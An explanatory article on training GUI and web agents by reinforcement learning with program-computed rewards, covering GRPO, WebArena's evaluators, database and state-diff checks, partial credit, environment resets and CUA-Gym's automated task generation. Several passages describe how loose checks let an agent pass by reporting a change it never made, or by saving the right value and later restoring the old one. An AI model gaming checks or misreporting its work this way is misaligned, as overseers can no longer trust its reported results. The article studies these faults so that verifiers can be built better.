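# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for GUI and web agents: checking the environment's state

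## How agents that use screens are trained, and where the reward comes from

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical user interface, the windows, menus and buttons on the screen. It looks at the screen and then clicks, types or scrolls. An agent that does this in a browser is a web agent. GUI agents can use software that offers no programming interface for other programs to call, and much software doesn't. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. This method needs a way to tell whether the agent did the task, and developers disagree about which way to use.

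The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of agents from the Shanghai company Qiji Zhifeng, includes a small office task. A user has a workbook of invoices and wants a PDF with the overdue ones highlighted. The agent might open the workbook, read down the column of due dates, colour the late rows, open the export menu and save. At the end the screen shows a spreadsheet with some coloured rows. This is weak evidence of success, because the last screenshot would look the same if the agent had exported the sheet before colouring it or closed the export dialog without saving. A person or a program has to open the PDF to check the result.

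### States, screens and actions

Researchers usually describe such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent makes a series of choices without seeing everything relevant to them. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), defines the parts of this model. At step t, the software has a latent state sₜ, which is everything true inside the machine, including the contents of files and databases, the settings and the running application's memory, whether or not the screen shows it. The agent receives only an observation oₜ. It picks an action aₜ, and the software moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. One complete attempt at the task is called a rollout.

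*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of working imitation websites, illustrates what these symbols stand for in a browser. The observation is the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the current page. The content can be a screenshot, the full tree of elements from which the browser draws the page, or the accessibility tree, a shorter version that keeps each relevant element's role, text and properties. The actions are the ones a person has: clicking, hovering, typing, pressing keys, scrolling, switching tabs and going to an address.

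In practice, the state sₜ and the observation oₜ differ widely. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen team, Huawei, 2026) notes that an agent needs to know things that never appear on screen, such as whether it has saved its work. A saved file can also differ from what the application displays. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, therefore takes in the whole history of observations and actions: π(aₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ).

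Agents usually receive a reward only at the end of a rollout. In the standard setting that Hu and colleagues describe, a rollout takes 50 to 200 steps and earns 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it does not. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, J(π) is the probability that a rollout receives a 1. Training therefore raises that probability, which matches the probability of completing the task only to the extent that the scores are correct.

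Developers usually begin by training the model to reproduce recorded demonstrations step by step, which is called supervised fine-tuning. A model trained only this way can do badly on long tasks, because one early error may leave it on screens that no demonstration covered for the rest of the task. If the agent errs at a rate of ε per step, the expected number of errors over H steps grows in proportion to Hε, but the loss in performance can grow in proportion to H²ε in the worst case. Reinforcement learning lets the agent practise from the screens it actually reaches. This practice is slow, because a real interface can take between half a second and two seconds per step. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes running up to 10,000 rollouts at once to compensate.

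### Learning from a group of rollouts

A single score of 1 doesn't show whether the agent is skilful or the task is easy. The usual remedy is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024 in which the agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point and the algorithm compares the attempts. In NorthCUA's training, each attempt runs in its own isolated copy of the environment, so its edits cannot affect the other attempts. Every attempt has the same request, files, checking program and budget.

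Each rollout then receives a group-relative advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely in future, a negative one makes them less likely, and the size sets the strength of the push. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight work out like this:

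| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The rarer a success is among the eight rollouts, the more strongly it is reinforced. At both ends of the table, where all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from eight long and expensive attempts. The standard deviation is also zero, so Alibaba's version of the formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the reward also varies among failed rollouts, for example by giving credit for well-formed output, the advantages can be nonzero even when every rollout fails.

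Developers choose their training tasks with this in mind. The NorthCUA team ran each candidate task at least five times and kept the ones with mixed outcomes. The Alibaba team also concentrates on tasks that the agent solves some of the time, but keeps the ones it never solves in a separate pool, because they may be the most useful later in training. It runs a few rollouts on these tasks and promotes a task to full training once the agent begins to solve it.

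The advantage is also imprecise, because all the actions in a rollout share it. If a successful rollout includes three pointless clicks, training reinforces them along with the decisive one, and only comparison over many groups can separate the useful click from the rest. This credit assignment problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

### From mathematics to software

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward. The main alternative for language models had been a learned model that predicts how much people would like an answer. RLVR became prominent through mathematics and code, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the model's code against tests. Hu and colleagues credit it for the advances in mathematical and multi-step reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January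 2025. DeepSeek-R1 also made GRPO popular. GRPO works well with RLVR because it needs only a score for each attempt, without the second, learned model that older methods use to estimate how well an attempt is going.

Software looked like the next suitable place for verifiable rewards because applications keep records, whereas most writing has no correct version to compare against. Hu and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that a program can read: the address the browser has reached, a predictable change in the page's elements, and a confirmed database transaction. If the user asked the agent to place an order, the program can check whether the shop's database contains it.

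Checking a GUI task is only partly like checking a mathematics answer, where the program reads one short piece of text that the model wrote to be checked. For a GUI task, the program has to inspect an environment that the agent has been changing for a hundred steps, and whoever writes the program must decide in advance which parts of that environment to check.

### Four sources of reward

Developers use four sources of reward. A format reward gives credit for output in the required form, for example reasoning inside the right tags followed by an action that the software can parse. An action-matching reward gives credit for a single action that matches a recorded correct one, such as a click inside the right button's box. A state check is a program that inspects the environment after the rollout and returns a score. For the invoice task, it would open the saved PDF and check what is highlighted.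 A model judge is a language or vision-language model that reads the record of the rollout, usually screenshots and actions, and decides whether the task succeeded.

One system can use all four. Alibaba's developers first train Qwen-UI-Agent on single actions. They reward the right type of action and the right target, and give zero if the output is malformed. They then train it on whole rollouts, where a program inspects the final state and returns a reward of 0 or 1. They use a model judge mostly outside the reward, to select good steps for supervised fine-tuning and to cross-check the programs' results.

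The label "verifiable" is too broad to determine which reward source to prefer. A program can check the format of an output or the position of a click as easily as the state of a database, and the survey lists GUI-R1, a 2025 agent that earned rewards for clicks inside the target box, as an example of RLVR. Hu and colleagues use the term even more broadly, counting an evaluator's judgment as a verifiable reward if it rests on observable evidence. Here, RLVR refers only to training with rewards that a program computes.

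Hu and colleagues argue in their survey that reward design is moving from "manually defined formatting heuristics" towards verification by feedback from the environment (addresses, page changes, form states and database records). The two technical reports support this claim for large systems, since both NorthCUA and Qwen-UI-Agent take the reward for whole rollouts from programs that check the outcome. But Hu and colleagues write that such signals remain incomplete for ambiguous goals, a particular user's preferences and safety constraints. They also describe a trend in the opposite direction, in which developers turn to models that judge other models because writing rules by hand becomes impractical as environments grow more complex. The survey therefore supports the view that reliance on formatting rules alone is declining, but gives less support to the view that state checks have become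 the dominant source of reward.

### False positives and false negatives

Any of these signals can produce false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a failed rollout scored as a success. For example, a check on the invoice task that looks only for a file with the right name would pass an empty PDF. A false negative is a successful rollout scored as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes one from WebArena, in a task that concerned recommendations of single books among the top ten posts in a books forum. The agent correctly listed all five, but WebArena's check marked it as a failure.

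In the earlier group, 2 of 8 rollouts succeed. If the signal wrongly passes one of the six failures, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.29, the same as the two successes, whose advantage falls from +1.73. If the signal wrongly fails one of the two successes, that correct rollout gets an advantage of −0.38, and training pushes the agent away from it.

False positives do the most damage on hard tasks, where the agent has the most to learn. If all eight rollouts fail but the reward signal marks one as a success, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and the group teaches the agent only to repeat a failure. A false negative does less harm. If only one rollout succeeds and the signal misses it, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

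### The test suites and their current scores

Three test suites appear repeatedly in the evidence on these signals. All three mainly use programs to score the agent, so their scores can contain the same two kinds of error.

WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's administration pages, with some tools such as a map. When it appeared in 2023, the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%. Many groups now use WebArena-Verified, which keeps the original setting but has audited tasks and reference answers and deterministic scoring (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). The largest NorthCUA model reaches 73.9% on it, against 71.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same comparison. The NorthCUA model completed 76.3% of the tasks on a single site but only 35.4% of those that span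 several sites. On a newer suite, *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the best agents complete 62.3% of the tasks.

OSWorld-Verified has 361 desktop tasks in real applications on the Ubuntu operating system. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced it as the successor to the original OSWorld of April 2024, on which the best model at first scored 12.2% and people 72.4%. CoAct-1, a system from 2025, reached 60.76% on the verified version, but scores are now much higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on the official leaderboard, and the top entry there scores 90.2%. The openJiuwen team report 93.5% outside the leaderboard, also with Claude Opus 5. They gained those ten points without training the model, by changing the software that decides what it sees and what it checks after each action. A high score is therefore poor evidence for any particular training signal unless the rest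 of the system stays fixed. Desktop work is also not yet solved. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 longer tasks, the best result in the NorthCUA team's comparison is 41.7% fully completed, by Claude Fable 5.1.

AndroidWorld does the same for phones, with 116 tasks in 20 apps. *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (2026) notes that programs both set up each task and check its completion. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that an agent running on the phone itself scored 86.5% over three trials of the full set. Scores on AndroidWorld depend heavily on who runs the test. FinalRun's developers published a score of 97.4% for their agent, but a re-run for *AndroidFlux* (2026) gave it 71.55%. Ying and colleagues measured about 59% for FinalRun when they used the same underlying model in every agent they compared.

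## How a program checks what the agent did

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks an agent to "change the delivery address of my latest order to 12 Mill Lane". *VisualAgentBench* (2024), a collection of agent tests that includes WebArena-Lite, a corrected subset of WebArena, has almost the same task with an address in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Whoever writes a state check for this task must decide which order counts as the latest, where the shop stores its address, which spellings to accept and when to check. These decisions can determine whether an attempt passes.

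### WebArena's three evaluators

WebArena's scoring code has three evaluators. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a harder set of tasks on the same websites, calls them string_match, url_match and program_html.

The string_match evaluator compares the agent's final written answer with a reference answer. Under exact_match the two must be identical, which suits a question whose answer is a single name. Under must_include the answer only has to contain the reference. For example, when the task is to find a customer by phone number, the answer must contain both the customer's name and email address. Under fuzzy_match a language model decides whether the two mean the same thing, so "2:58" can match "2h58min". This means WebArena's scoring is not purely programmatic. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with 39.

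The url_match evaluator compares the address of the page where the agent stopped with the expected address. For example, if the user asks to see the code changes awaiting their review, the expected address points to the list filtered by their username.

The program_html evaluator checks tasks that change something on the site. It runs a locator, a short piece of code that fetches the relevant content by querying a database, calling the site's API or selecting a page element. It then compares that content with what the task requires. For example, one task asks the agent to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The locator finds the newest post, opens it and extracts its text. The post passes if its URL contains "/f/nyc", the forum for New York, and its text contains "a car in NYC".

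A task can use several evaluators. The code multiplies their scores, so a zero from any evaluator makes the whole score zero (documentation of OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*). *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used these scores of 0 and 1 directly as the reward for reinforcement learning.

### The address task under each kind of check

Suppose that five agents attempt the address task. Each one finishes on the order's page, which includes a form for editing the address, and reports "I have changed the address to 12 Mill Lane". Only some of them have done so:

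| What the agent did | Answer text | Final URL | Address on the open page | Order record in the database | State diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved "12 Mill Lane" | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Only opened the order | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Typed the address but did not save it | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Saved "12 Mill Ln" | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
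| Saved "12 Mill Lane" and deleted another saved address | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

**Answer text.** A check on the answer tests only what the agent wrote. This is the right evidence for a question, but not for a change to the shop's records, because the agent can report a change it didn't make. The answer still matters when the change is impossible, for example because the order has already shipped. The database should then stay unchanged, but it would also be unchanged if the agent had done nothing, so checking the database can't distinguish the two cases. WebArena expects the answer "N/A" for impossible tasks. *Handling of Unachievable Tasks*, by the software company ServiceNow, explains that WebArena-Verified, which ServiceNow maintains, replaced "N/A" with specific codes, such as one for an action that the site does not allow.

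**Final URL.** The order page has the same address before and after the edit, so a URL check passes an agent that only opened the page. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes the same error in the original WebArena, where an agent could pass a data-retrieval task by reaching the right page without retrieving anything. WebArena-Verified requires the agent to return a structured answer that states the type of operation, its outcome and any data retrieved, and the agent must pass every evaluator for the task.

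**Page elements and form state.** A check on a page element selects part of the page and compares its content with the expected text. If it reads the address box in the open form, it is reading form state, which is whatever someone has typed, ticked or selected, saved or not. This is the right check for some WebArena tasks, in which the user asks for a refund request to be drafted in the shop's contact form and adds "Don't submit yet", so the draft exists only in the form. For the address task, the check should load the order page again, which normally discards unsaved text. WebArena's page evaluator can do this because it can open a page before reading the elements.

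Text matching can reject correct values and accept wrong ones. A must_include check for "12 Mill Lane" rejects "12 Mill Ln", although it is the same address, and accepts "112 Mill Lane", which contains the required text. WebArena-Verified reduces errors from spelling differences by converting both values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" match. An address check could do the same for "Ln" and "Lane" if its author anticipated the abbreviation. The expected value can also be wrong. In one WebArena task, the user asks to change an order's address to "456 Oak Avenue, New York, NY, 10001". The original check also required "Apartment 5B", which the request never mentioned, and *VisualAgentBench* removed that requirement.

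**Saved files and settings.** If the customer kept orders in a spreadsheet instead, the check would open the saved workbook and read the address in the latest order's row. A check on settings reads a stored preference, such as the account's default delivery address. It would be the wrong check here, because an agent could change the default for future orders without changing the existing order. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025) corrects a similar ambiguity in tau-bench, a test suite for customer-service agents. One simulated customer wanted a new default address, and the correction added a line saying that the order's address did not need to change.

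**Database records.** A database check queries the shop's own record of the order. It passes only if the change was saved, so it catches an agent that typed the address and stopped without saving it. It doesn't solve the spelling problem, because the database holds whatever the agent entered. Whoever writes the check also needs to know the database's field names. Another correction to tau-bench fixed an expected order address that had "NY" under "province", whereas the order records use "state". A check that compared records with that address would have rejected a correct one.

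A **state diff** compares the whole environment before and after the rollout. For the address task, it should show one changed field, along with routine changes that the check has to exclude, such as the time of the last edit. It also catches the deleted address. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues warn about unintended changes like this in *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains*.

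### Reading the state of desktop applications

Desktop applications store their state in different places. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 applications. Each application has a verifier, a Python program that runs on the same virtual desktop and answers queries about the application's state. A language-model agent writes the verifiers, which support an average of about 18 queries each. The average task has about seven checks.

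The verifiers use whichever inspection channel is most reliable for the application:

- For browsers, they use the debugging protocol, an interface that lets another program inspect the running browser and its pages.
- For LibreOffice, they can use UNO, the office suite's programming interface, to read an open document's contents and formatting.
- For applications that keep settings, history or bookmarks in a user profile, they query the profile's SQLite database, a small database held in an ordinary file.
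- For many documents, they open the saved file and parse its contents.

Some verifiers also use D-Bus, a system through which Linux programs exchange messages, or the accessibility information that applications provide for screen readers.

These channels reveal differences that a screenshot may not show. In one spreadsheet task, the agent must calculate sales commissions with a formula. The verifier checks that the cell contains an IF formula as well as the correct value, so an agent that typed in the right number instead of a formula would fail.

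The choice of channel also affects how the check treats unsaved work. A query to a running application can return edits that exist only in memory, while the file on disk doesn't include them. In applications where saving matters, OpenComputer's test software tries to save the work before checking it. An agent that edited the document correctly but didn't save it can then still pass. As a result, checking the file afterward can't show whether the agent saved it.

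A program cannot check every outcome. In the diagram editor Draw.io, a verifier can confirm that the boxes and an arrow exist, but may not be able to check whether the arrow connects the right two boxes. Wei, Ma and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks because each had at least one criterion that needed a visual judgment.

### Testing the verifiers

The agent that writes each verifier puts it through ordinary software tests before use, running a test plan against the real application with realistic documents. The tests cover cases that should pass, cases that should fail, missing files, and applications that are not running. The agent repairs any query that fails and retests it.

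A second stage looks for errors that these tests miss. A strong agent attempts about 15 easy or moderate tasks per application, and the system freezes the final state of each attempt. The verifier and a model judge then separately score each attempt, criterion by criterion. If they disagree and the system attributes the error to the verifier, the system repairs the verifier and runs it again on the frozen state. The system may change only the checking code and its documentation, so it cannot make the scores agree by altering the task or the attempt.

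One such error involved darktable, a photo-editing program. The agent had to import three photographs, give each a star rating and attach a tag to all of them. It succeeded in 53 steps, but the verifier marked four of the ten criteria as failed. The verifier had looked for the tag definitions in the database file library.db, but darktable keeps them in data.db. The query produced an error because the table did not exist, and the verifier treated the error as proof that the tag was missing. A safer design would report a broken query separately from a failed task, so that a fault in the verifier does not lower the agent's score.

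In a test of this second stage on 450 attempts, the verifier and the judge disagreed at least once on 159. The system traced 76 of these cases, about one in six of all attempts, to the verifier and repaired 68 of them within three rounds. Agreement with human verdicts on a separate set of 120 tasks rose from 85.2% to 94.1%, so the repairs did more than make the verifiers match the judge. But this process finds errors only where the verifier and the judge disagree, so it misses any mistake they both make.

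### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

A task with several checks needs a rule for combining them. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. OpenComputer instead gives partial credit, where the reward is the share of checks passed, R = N_pass / N_total.

One of its tasks uses Zotero, a program for organising references. The agent must create a collection called Papers, a collection called Vision inside it, and a collection called Object Detection inside Vision. Three checks test whether the collections exist, and two test whether Vision and Object Detection are inside the right parents. An agent that creates all three collections side by side passes only the first three checks, so it earns 0.6 with partial credit and 0 without it.

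The effect on training depends on the other rollouts in the group. Here are the group-relative advantages for three groups of eight:

| Group of eight rollouts | Scoring | All nested correctly | Created side by side | Nothing created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 4 side by side, 2 nothing | All-or-nothing | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Partial credit | +1.26 | +0.14 | −1.54 |
| 4 side by side, 4 nothing | All-or-nothing | none | 0 | 0 |
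| | Partial credit | none | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 correct, 7 side by side | All-or-nothing | +2.65 | −0.38 | none |
| | Partial credit | +2.65 | −0.38 | none |

Partial credit helps most when no rollout succeeds, because the agent can still learn to create the collections. When two rollouts succeed and the others vary, partial credit slightly reinforces the side-by-side attempts, even though they fail the task. When one rollout succeeds and the other seven all earn 0.6, the two methods give identical advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap when a group has only two different rewards.

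The two scores can also differ widely for the same agent. In OpenComputer's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fully completed 68.3% of the tasks but earned an average reward of 88.4%. Since every completed task earns 1, it must have passed about 63% of the checks on the tasks it failed. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 64.4% of the tasks, the figure is about 34%. Partial credit would therefore give GPT-5.4 much more reward for its failed tasks, although the two agents complete nearly the same number of tasks.

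Some checks pass before the agent does anything. One music task asks the agent to arrange a piano piece for four instruments, and two of its nine listed checks require that the original file still exists and that the piece still has four measures in the same time signature. These checks detect damage, but under partial credit they also give an agent that does nothing 2/9 of the reward. However, partial credit reduces the harm from a faulty verifier. The correct darktable attempt would have earned 0.6 before the repair, instead of 0.

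### Setup, reset and isolation

A check on the final state is informative only if its author knows the starting state. For the address task, the setup has to log the customer in, create the orders and give the latest one an address other than 12 Mill Lane. OpenComputer starts each task on a fresh virtual desktop and loads the necessary files, user profiles and settings. WebArena puts each website in a Docker container, a package holding the site's software and data. To reset a site, the tester deletes the container and starts another from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. The tester can skip the reset after tasks that only involve looking up information, because they leave the data unchanged.

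Without a reset, one successful rollout can make the check on the next unreliable. The order already has the new address, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check. The reset also determines which order is the latest. Some checks in WebArena-Lite-v2, a revised test set described in *ScaleCUA* (2025), use a fixed order number for the "most recent order". This works as long as every rollout begins with the same orders. If an earlier rollout has bought something, the agent may correctly edit the newest order while the check examines an older one.

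Rollouts that run at the same time also need to be isolated from each other. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues give each rollout its own browser with its own cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. This separates the browser sessions, but the rollouts may still share the shop's data. If eight browsers edited the same order in one shared database, a single success could make all eight rollouts pass, and every advantage would then be zero. If some rollouts ended before the successful save and others after it, training would reinforce the later ones for another agent's work.

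Wei, Yao and colleagues give a related example in which one task has the agent log out of an account and the next has it edit the profile. They treat this as a reason to train the agent on its own current behaviour, so that it can learn to log back in. But carrying state from one task to the next also makes the reward noisier, because a task's difficulty then depends on what came before it.

Full isolation requires many copies of the software, each of which can be large. WebArena's original copy of GitLab, the code-hosting site, takes up more than 100 gigabytes. In February 2026, ServiceNow released versions of the WebArena containers up to 92% smaller, according to its *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*.

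### Different routes to the same result

A check on the final state ignores how the agent got there. The customer's agent could find the order through the account menu, through a search or by going directly to its page. It could also mistype the address and correct it before saving. The database record would be the same each time. In its tutorial on web agents, Liquid AI, which develops small language models, gives this variety as a reason to use reinforcement learning, because collecting demonstrations of every valid route is impractical.

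The same checks can score agents that don't use the graphical interface, which a reward for matching recorded clicks could not do. Wei, Ma and colleagues compared graphical and command-line use on 343 tasks in 14 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of the tasks by clicking and typing on the screen, taking 622 seconds per task on average. Through the command line, it completed 67.2%, averaging 141 seconds per task.

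For tasks that change a site, WebArena-Verified instead records the requests that the browser sends to the server and checks their addresses, contents and status codes, according to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*. For the address task, the check could require a request that submits "12 Mill Lane" for the right order and receives a successful response. This method still works when the page layout changes, and testers can rescore old attempts without running the site again. It cannot check what text appears on the page.

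A check that looks for a particular browser request can reject a correct result, because the request is part of how the agent did the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that an agent called Baya can create the requested forum post without sending the request that WebArena-Verified expects, so the check does not recognise the post. For tasks of this kind, the researchers therefore kept WebArena's original outcome checks and used the corrected instructions from WebArena-Verified.

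### When to look

Some results are temporary. A shop may display "Address updated" for three seconds, and a check that looks for the message after the rollout will miss it. If the user only wants to see an order, an agent may open the right page and then return to the home page, and a check on the final URL will mark the agent as having failed.

*WebRISE* (2026), a method for testing websites written by AI models, separates conditions that must hold at some point during the interaction from those that must hold in the final stable state. A confirmation message belongs to the first kind and a delivery address to the second. If the address only had to be right at some point, an agent could save the right address, 12 Mill Lane, then restore the old one and still pass. Some phone tasks in *VisualAgentBench* have this weakness. To score an alarm task, the benchmark checks whether the recorded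 sequence includes the right alarm time and an alarm that is switched on, so an agent that later switched the alarm off could pass.

Delayed writes cause errors even when the condition is right. An agent may change an address, click "Save" and finish while the change is still in the server's queue. A check that runs immediately finds the old address and returns a false negative. A check that reads the page can return a false positive if the page displays the new address before the server has accepted it and the server then rejects the change.

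The usual precaution is to read the stored record repeatedly until the expected value appears and remains stable, or until a deadline passes. A longer deadline catches slower writes but delays the score of every failed rollout, because the check waits the full time for a value that never appears.

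## The case for making the outcome check the main reward

State checks take work to write and are easy to get slightly wrong, but many developers want them to supply most of the reward for whole rollouts. They argue that a program can use information that isn't shown on the screen, returns the same result for the same state, contains no learned judge for the agent to fool, and lets the agent complete the task in its own way. Some of these claims hold only if the check is well written.

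### The four premises

The first premise is that a program can read state that a screenshot may not show. In a tutorial by NVIDIA (2026), an agent files support requests in a browser. On one task, the untrained agent found the right customer and entered the right details, but saved the request with Normal priority instead of Urgent. The verifier reads the application's state, so it could fail the attempt on that one stored value. Any state check has this access. However, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), whose *CUA-GYM* system generates training tasks automatically, note that a program checks only what its author thought to include, so it may pass a chart that has the right values but no axis labels.

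The second premise is that a program's scores are repeatable and people can inspect how it produces them. If eight rollouts end in the same state, a program gives them all the same score. A judge whose verdicts vary might pass only one of them, and training would reinforce a rollout no better than the rest. Wang and colleagues cite ZeroGUI, a 2025 system that scored rollouts with a vision-language model, whose developers found that false positives destabilised training. People can also read a program, rerun it on a saved state and fix it. Hu and colleagues call rewards from such programs more auditable than people's preference labels, but warn against assuming that they are complete or impossible to game.

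A checking program always gives the same verdict on the same final state if it calls no model and the software has finished saving its changes. That verdict can still be wrong, and a faulty program makes the same mistake on every similar rollout. This pushes training steadily in the wrong direction, whereas random errors would partly cancel out over many groups of rollouts.

The third premise is that the agent has no judge to persuade. A confident final message or a convincing screenshot has no effect on a program that compares a stored priority with "Urgent". This holds only if the check contains no model, and some checks described as programmatic do contain one, such as WebArena's fuzzy_match. CUA-Gym's instructions for image and video tasks require an untouched copy of the original file, so that the reward program can pass both the original and edited versions to a vision model. A program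 without a model can still have loopholes, such as a missing condition.

The fourth premise is that an outcome check leaves the agent free to choose its route. One of CUA-Gym's imitation applications is a sales database with a form of about 25 fields. The check compares the stored values, so the agent can fill in the fields in any order and from any screen. In training, the agent used this freedom to combine actions. It began by issuing about one action per turn and learned to issue between 1.4 and 1.9, for example opening the File menu, choosing Export and choosing PDF in a single turn. Its rollouts became 33–45% shorter at the same success rate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limit on turns, since a rollout that runs out of turns tends to receive less reward than one that finishes.

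A check on the final state lets the agent take any route, but it can still be too strict about the result. In one CUA-Gym spreadsheet task, the agent must pad employee numbers with zeros. The published check searches the first formula for the text "A2", so it would reject a formula that uses "A$2", which refers to the same cell and gives the same answer.

### WebAgent-R1: training on success or failure alone

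*WebAgent-R1* (2025) was an early demonstration that reinforcement learning can train web agents when the only reward comes from a program that checks whether the whole task succeeded. Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, on WebArena's websites. The agents read each page's HTML and saw no screenshots. Because one page can take up thousands of tokens (the units of text a model processes), the training software replaced earlier pages with short placeholders but kept the full list of past actions.

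The models first imitated 9,460 recorded demonstrations. They then practised on 647 WebArena tasks, using a version of GRPO adapted to many-step rollouts. WebArena's checks gave each rollout a 1 or a 0. The researchers tested the agents on the remaining 165 tasks, which make up WebArena-Lite:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
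| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

For Qwen, each of the two stages added 13.9 percentage points. For Llama, reinforcement learning added 24.2 of the 36.3 points gained. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger general model at the time, scored 39.4% without training on these sites.

The imitation stage was necessary. When the researchers skipped it, the Qwen model ended slightly below its original 6.1%. It often produced incomplete actions, such as commands missing a required argument, so it rarely earned any reward to learn from. Adding long written reasoning to the demonstrations raised the score before reinforcement learning to 24.5% but lowered the final score from 33.9% to 30.3%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the fixed reasoning patterns limited how much the agent explored.

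The closest competitor, WebRL, trains a separate model to judge outcomes and reached 42.4% with the same Llama model. The gap to 44.8% is about four tasks out of 165, and the two methods also differ in how they collect training data. An agent can therefore reach a similar score without a learned judge, but the comparison is weak evidence that the program's reward was better. The gains were also uneven across sites. During reinforcement learning, Qwen's score rose from 16.7% to 53.3% on the code-hosting site but fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum.

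### The cost of writing checks by hand

WebAgent-R1 could rely on checks that WebArena's developers had already written, but larger training sets need many more. In software engineering, public code often comes with tests that can serve as rewards, but GUI tasks have no equivalent supply. Bowen Wang, first author of *CUA-GYM*, and his team tried using human experts. *We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents* (Wang, 2026) reports that people with PhD-level expertise each produced about three to five verified tasks per working day. At that rate, one person would need about 6,400 to 10,700 working days to produce the 32,112 tasks in CUA-Gym.

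Almost all of these experts were already using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to draft the reward programs. They ran each draft and gave the agent the errors to fix. Wang concluded that the agent could run this loop without the experts.

### How CUA-Gym generates a task and its check

Each CUA-Gym task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a reward program. A language model first writes the instruction, along with a longer description of what must exist at the start and what a correct result contains. A coordinating agent called the Orchestrator then prepares two virtual machines and starts two more agents:

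1. The Generator writes a script for the starting state and another for the solved state, and runs them on separate machines.
2. The Discriminator writes the reward program. It can read the instruction, the longer description and a guide to the application, and it can inspect both machines through a restricted interface. It cannot open the Generator's scripts or working folder. The developers call this restriction the information barrier.
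3. The reward program scores both machines. It must give the solved state exactly 1 and the starting state exactly 0. Both setup scripts must run without errors, and the reward program must not contain any of six forbidden code patterns.
4. If any of these conditions fails, the Discriminator writes feedback and the Generator revises its scripts. The system discards the task after five unsuccessful rounds.

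One task asks the agent to add an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario to a budget workbook. In the first round, the Generator's solved version used the pessimistic figures for both. The Discriminator had taken the expected figures from the task, so its program gave this version a score of only 0.65. Its feedback identified the wrong figures, and the Generator corrected them in the second round. If the Discriminator had copied the expected figures from the Generator's script, its program would have accepted the wrong ones.

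The reward can be any number from 0 to 1, with partial credit for parts of the task. The Discriminator's instructions forbid points for anything that is already true at the start, so an agent cannot earn credit for doing nothing, as it could in OpenComputer's music task. In a shop task from Wang's *CUA-Gym* slides, the agent must move two products to a new vendor and add a sentence to their descriptions. Each new vendor name earns 0.25 and each new description earns 0.20. The agent earns the last 0.10 if the other two products stay unchanged.

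Accepted tasks go through two filters. In the first, models from several developers vote on whether the task is clear, feasible and suitable for training. This filter rejected about 3,100 tasks. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times, and both the reward program and a vision-language judge score the results. If their average scores differ too much, the Discriminator revises the reward program. This filter removed 1,278 tasks, which were mostly impossible for Claude or too easy. Together the filters removed about 12% of the tasks that had passed the first loop. CUA-Gym uses a model judge to find faulty checks, but the check provides the reward in training.

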